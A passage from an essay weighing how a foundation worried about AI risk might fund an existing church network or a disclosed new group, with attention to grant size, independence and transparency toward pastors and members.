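The foundation could instead support an existing church network that already worries about AI. If the network has a budget of $3 million, a yearly grant of $500,000 would be about 14% of its new total, which is enough to matter but not so much that the network couldn't give it up. The pastors would hear from people they had trusted for years, and the network could disclose the grant and keep criticising its donor. The foundation would have to accept that the network might spend the money on work about chatbots and children and never mention extinction.

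This option can also go wrong, because a funder that backs only existing opinions still affects which ones people hear, as the CIA did. A grant ten times the network's budget would effectively make the network a new organization created by the foundation, even if it kept its old name. Paying several years in advance would help, because the network could then disagree with the foundation without fearing for next year's salaries.

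The foundation's best choice is to fund the existing network, if the network wants the money and can tell its members about it. Otherwise the foundation should start a new group and disclose its link to the group from the first invitation. If hardly any pastors join on those terms, the foundation will have learned that they do not want it as a sponsor, and it can still publish its case under its own name.
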